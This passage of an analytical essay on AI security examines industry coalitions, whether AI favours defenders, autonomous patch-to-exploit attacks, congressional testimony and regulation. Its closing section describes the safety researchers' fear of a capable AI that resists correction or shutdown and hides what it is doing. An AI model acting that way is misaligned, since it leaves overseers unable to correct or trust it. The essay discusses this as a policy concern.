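The best argument for CoSAI is that supply chains cross company boundaries. A hospital might run a model from one developer on another company's cloud, with tools from a third. Signatures and provenance are useful only if all of these suppliers use formats that the hospital's software can read. No single company can arrange that, and if Google controlled a format, customers might suspect it of favouring Google's products. Free, open tools also help small projects like LiteLLM, which have far fewer security staff than Google even though millions of people install them.

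One objection to the coalition's guidance is that the companies writing it are the ones it would constrain. Its principles for agents call for human governance and accountability, firm bounds on what an agent can do, and enough transparency to verify its behaviour. These are very close to the three rules Díaz and colleagues had published for Google two months earlier. Other members may simply have agreed that the rules were good, but a coalition of AI suppliers is unlikely to recommend, for example, that customers avoid agents for sensitive work until someone solves prompt injection.

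Compliance is also voluntary. CoSAI cannot inspect a member's systems or punish a company that ignores its advice, and a company can join without changing how it builds anything. The growing number of partners therefore reflects interest in the coalition, but it doesn't measure how many firms follow its guidance or whether those firms suffer fewer attacks.

OASIS Open gave "the fragmented landscape of AI security" as a reason for creating CoSAI, but a new body can add to the fragmentation. A company that wants advice on securing AI can now turn to SAIF, CoSAI, OpenSSF, NIST's risk framework or the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. Some overlap is harmless, and Google's donation of its Risk Map data at least gives the industry a common list to work from, but a small firm may still struggle to decide which document to read first.

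More guidance would probably not have protected LiteLLM in October, because its staff already knew they had to revoke the key and had a strict rule for approving releases, which they later relaxed. Tools that automatically revoke exposed keys, or block an agent from getting an owner's token, would have been more useful. They are also closer to the security building blocks Hansen called for, which developers would not have to think about. By that standard, CoSAI's software and shared formats matter more than its papers.

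## Does AI favour defenders, as Hansen argues, and what does he want from governments?

AI helps defenders most when a supplier can find a flaw, fix it and deliver the fix to every user automatically. Where customers have to install fixes themselves, the events of 2026 seem to favour attackers. Hansen believes defenders can gain the advantage if they adopt AI quickly. He wants governments to lead on AI policy, replace old computer systems and accept some risk from AI to get its benefits.

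### More defenders than attackers

Hansen starts from the defender's dilemma, the idea that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender must succeed every time. On The Secure Developer, he imagined one attacker defeating a big company's 3,000 security staff. He said AI would make that attacker somewhat better but would improve each of the 3,000 by just as much. He thought defenders outnumbered attackers by "a couple of orders of magnitude", or roughly a hundred to one, and concluded that "defenders get better, faster".

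But if AI doubles everyone's output, the company still has 3,000 times the attacker's capacity. Hansen's argument works only if defenders' efforts add up in a way that attackers' efforts do not. They often do, because once developers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the fix is safe from it. Thousands of defenders fixing flaws twice as fast could reduce the number left to exploit, even if attackers also search twice as fast.

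Defenders have to use AI for any of this to happen. Hansen usually warns them with the proverb about the cobbler's children, who go without shoes while their father makes them for everyone else. In Brunswick Review, he applied it to security staff who are too busy worrying about artificial general intelligence to use AI themselves. His teams at Google use it for dull work such as summarising incidents and writing tickets. *How Google approaches critical security topics, from fundamentals to AI* (Hansen, 2026) describes agents that sort security alerts and hunt for intruders. Human analysts remain involved for now, but the aim is a system that defends itself.

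Agents also weaken the argument from numbers, because one attacker can run many of them. Michael Coates, a venture capitalist and former chief information security officer, testified beside Hansen in December 2025 that autonomous systems do not get tired. He cited a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten human testers at breaking into a live network, at a fraction of the cost. If agents do most of the attacking and defending, computing power matters more than the number of people on each side. Google has far more computing power than any criminal gang, but a small hospital may not.

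### When there is more to defend

On the podcast, Podjarny raised a different objection. If AI increases the number of systems as much as it increases productivity, defenders have more to protect and their advantage disappears. Hansen replied that this was a big reason for Google's work on SAIF, since attackers could use AI against any online service, including those that do not use AI. That is a good reason for everyone to improve their security, but it does not show that they will do so faster than they add new systems.

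A simple, illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a company has several independent weak points, each equally likely to hold, and an attacker gets in if any one fails. The chance that they all hold is the chance that one holds, raised to the power of the number of weak points.

| Weak points | Chance that each one holds | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 37% |
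| 1,000 | 99.95% | 61% |
| 2,000 | 99.95% | 37% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 61% |

In the second row, AI has halved the chance that each point fails, and the company is much safer. In the third, the company has also used AI to build twice as many systems, which cancels the gain. In the last row, the company gets the same benefit as in the second by retiring half of its weak points, without improving the rest. This is one reason Hansen talks so much about replacing old technology.

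The percentages don't estimate anyone's actual risk. Real weak points are not independent, because one flaw in a shared package can expose hundreds of systems at once. A single failure also isn't always a disaster if the company has other layers of defence.

### What Google's tools can do

Hansen's best evidence that AI favours defenders is Big Sleep, an AI system that looks for zero-days, flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Google DeepMind built it with Project Zero, Google's team for finding such flaws. In written testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Hansen describes how Big Sleep found a flaw that attackers already knew about and intended to use. Google reported it in time for a fix. Coates also cited Big Sleep's discovery of a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program.

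"Finding vulnerabilities is only half of the battle," Hansen wrote. To help fix them, Google developed CodeMender, an agent that looks for the root cause of a flaw, writes a fix and checks that it works. He predicted that it would be "the most significant security advancement in many years". In July 2026 Google began offering it to customers as a managed service. Poireault (2026) reported in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* that it builds and runs attacks inside a sealed environment that the customer controls, to check whether a suspected flaw is exploitable. That should save developers time on false alarms.

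In September, Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan (2026) wrote in *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* that Google also uses agents to scan every change to the hundreds of millions of lines of code that run its infrastructure. The agents stop "hundreds of vulnerabilities per month" before the code goes into use, they say. This is the ideal case for Hansen's argument because Google finds the flaws, fixes them and runs the software itself, so customers don't have to do anything. But they also say that AI is speeding up the writing of code, which makes securing it harder. Podjarny raises the same objection, and settling it would require a count of the flaws that got through as well as those that were stopped.

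AI is also better at finding some flaws than others. In a paper described by IT Brief Australia, Google says agents work best when there is a clear test of success, such as whether a program crashes. It is more cautious about their ability to find errors in business logic and authorisation. For example, if a bank's website lets a customer see someone else's statement, nothing crashes, and an agent has to understand the bank's rules to recognise the error.

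### The slow part is installing the fix

Coates told Congress that the difficulty for many organisations had always been installing fixes, rather than knowing about flaws. He cited figures from Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches. Organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days to do so. For flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, the median time for attackers to begin mass exploitation was five days. The two medians cover different sets of flaws, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give an exact gap, but attackers clearly have time to exploit flaws before organisations fix them.

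The backlog has since grown. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reported more than 100,000 recorded flaws by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck credited most of the increase to AI. The rise is partly good news, since a flaw has to be found before anyone can fix it. But VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, so the number they exploit has about doubled. The new flaws may also be more serious. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reported Google's finding that flaws discovered by AI are more likely to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

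Flaws are not being fixed as fast as AI finds them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covered a critical review by VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The review counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix. Some of the others may be recent, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who now receive reports much faster than they can deal with them. Tools like CodeMender could help by sending a tested fix with each report, though a maintainer still has to review it.

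### Attacks with no human operator

In 2025, Google Cloud wrote that it had not seen "anything like an agentic attacker". That November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its model Claude to run most of an espionage campaign. In May 2026, Google identified the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google Cloud said its discovery of the flaw may have prevented this, which gives Hansen's argument some support.

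Then, in November, Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that Google's researchers found a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server, along with data stolen from victims. Without human direction, the system compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security update, identified the flaw the update had fixed, wrote an attack and launched it at computers that had not yet installed the update. Only two months earlier, Google had reported seeing no fully autonomous attacks of this kind on real targets.

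This attack exploits the fixes that defenders publish. Each fix reveals where the flaw was, so a tool that produces fixes faster also gives attackers more clues, and anyone slow to install the fixes is worse off. Within a day of the disclosure of two flaws in products from PaperCut, a maker of print management software, security researchers had used language models to build working attacks. A campaign that also seems to have relied on language models started four days after the disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations. A company that took 32 days to install the fixes would still have been unprotected at that point.

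The new tools are still crude. Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that some of their attacks fail, and that they often leave traces security teams can recognise. Google did not say how many organisations exploit_agent had broken into. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said that most attackers "are still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a larger scale. This fits Hansen's view that the basics matter most, but it counts against his prediction, because these are the flaws defenders are slowest to deal with.

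Hansen may still be right in the long run. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects code to become harder to exploit than ever once developers build AI checks into their work. But deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security products business, calls the transition "a critical window of risk". Hansen was less confident before Congress than he had been on the podcast, saying in his closing remarks that "the numbers game doesn't work for us right now with all this legacy software".

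### What Hansen told Congress

Hansen testified before two subcommittees of the House Committee on Homeland Security on 17 December 2025, alongside Coates, Logan Graham of Anthropic and Eddy Zervigon of the encryption company Quantum XChange. Much of the discussion was about the Chinese campaign that Anthropic had reported the month before.

Representative Seth Magaziner asked what regulation was needed to ensure that commercial AI products had adequate guardrails, and suggested that the country should set a baseline. Hansen answered that Google had released SAIF and SAIF 2.0, and that CoSAI was helping to set standards and publishing free software to implement them. He did not say whether any standard should be compulsory or what should happen to a company that ignored one. Magaziner was nearly out of time and did not press him.

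Representative Dale Strong asked each witness what the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency should prioritise if money was short. Hansen chose "modernization". Graham and Coates chose better sharing of threat information, and Coates added autonomous defences. Hansen's choice follows from his view that old, badly maintained software is the main weakness, and the illustrative calculation above supports it. The choice also suits Google's cloud business. When Strong asked whether putting so much sensitive work in the cloud created a new, widespread risk, Hansen replied that the cloud was helping to clean up old technology and that the market needed competition. He did not say what would happen if a major provider failed.

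Hansen supported renewing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they share data about threats. He also wanted more information sharing within each industry, because he expected AI to cause problems specific to fields such as health care and energy.

When Hansen was asked why the United States should work with its allies on AI security guidance, he recalled that grain leaving Ukraine by rail had to change trains at the Polish border because Soviet track had a different gauge. He wanted American technology to be "the railroad gauge of the 21st Century". This is an argument for common standards, but also for other countries to buy American products.

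After the hearing, Representative James Walkinshaw sent the witnesses written questions. The three for Hansen were about the security benefits of cloud computing, and his replies describe Google Cloud's features at length without discussing regulation. Walkinshaw asked Anthropic's Graham about keeping AI safe as computing changes. In reply, Graham asked Congress to give the government's AI testing centre a permanent legal basis, set up formal channels for sharing intelligence and keep export controls on advanced chips.

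### Tradeoffs and binding rules

Hansen's fullest statement on policy is in Brunswick Review. He said that private companies were currently leading on AI safety and security, and that "we need the public sector to lead" and to accept some tradeoffs. Otherwise, he argued, fewer people would get new medicines and power generation would progress less. "Let's not shut down the innovations because we're afraid of the tradeoffs," he said. He did not name any risk that governments should accept or refuse, which is the difficult part of such decisions. It is also unclear from these remarks what he thinks of a temporary slowdown.

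Hansen said each industry would need its own controls, because a hospital and an airline can tolerate different risks and an AI developer cannot know the details of both. This suggests he would prefer much of the regulation to come from health and transport regulators rather than from one set of rules for all AI, though he did not say so directly.

The case for binding rules begins with Hansen's own complaint that some AI providers neglect basic security. Voluntary guidance has little effect on these companies, and much of the harm falls on their customers, who usually cannot inspect a product's security. A careful company may also lose sales to a careless one that releases its product sooner, and a rule that applies to both removes that disadvantage.

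The main argument against such rules is that the technology changes too fast for them. Hansen said it was changing "week to week", and a law requiring a particular filter against prompt injection could be out of date before it took effect. But a law does not have to specify the technology. It could require companies to report serious incidents or let outsiders test their systems. A reporting rule could have settled whether Google had to disclose Gemini's break-ins, instead of leaving the decision to Google.

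Governments have started to move in this direction. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). In the United States, Google and five other companies have made voluntary commitments to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

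### Two meanings of losing control

Hansen put "loss of control" first in his February 2026 list of risks to AI infrastructure. He meant that a company could lose track of how its business processes use AI, and he called this "an issue of governance". Suppose a bank lets an agent approve small loans. Over a year, different departments allow it to approve larger ones, and nobody records who agreed to this or who can switch the agent off. The bank has lost control, even though the agent did what its users asked. Hansen proposes one system of oversight for product launches, software development and business procedures.

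Many AI safety researchers use the same phrase for a different danger. They fear that a very capable AI system pursuing its own goal would resist people's attempts to correct it or shut it down, perhaps by hiding what it was doing. Better record-keeping would not be enough in that case, because a governance review assumes that the system will behave afterwards as it did during the review and will stop when the right person tells it to.

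Strict limits on what an agent can do, enforced by software outside the model, protect the bank whether the danger comes from careless staff or from the agent itself. But to guard against an agent that resists, the bank would also have to test those limits as if the agent were a skilled intruder looking for a way around them. This matters for Hansen's plans because an autonomous defence system would need wide powers over a company's network, and the faster it acted, the less time people would have to check its decisions.
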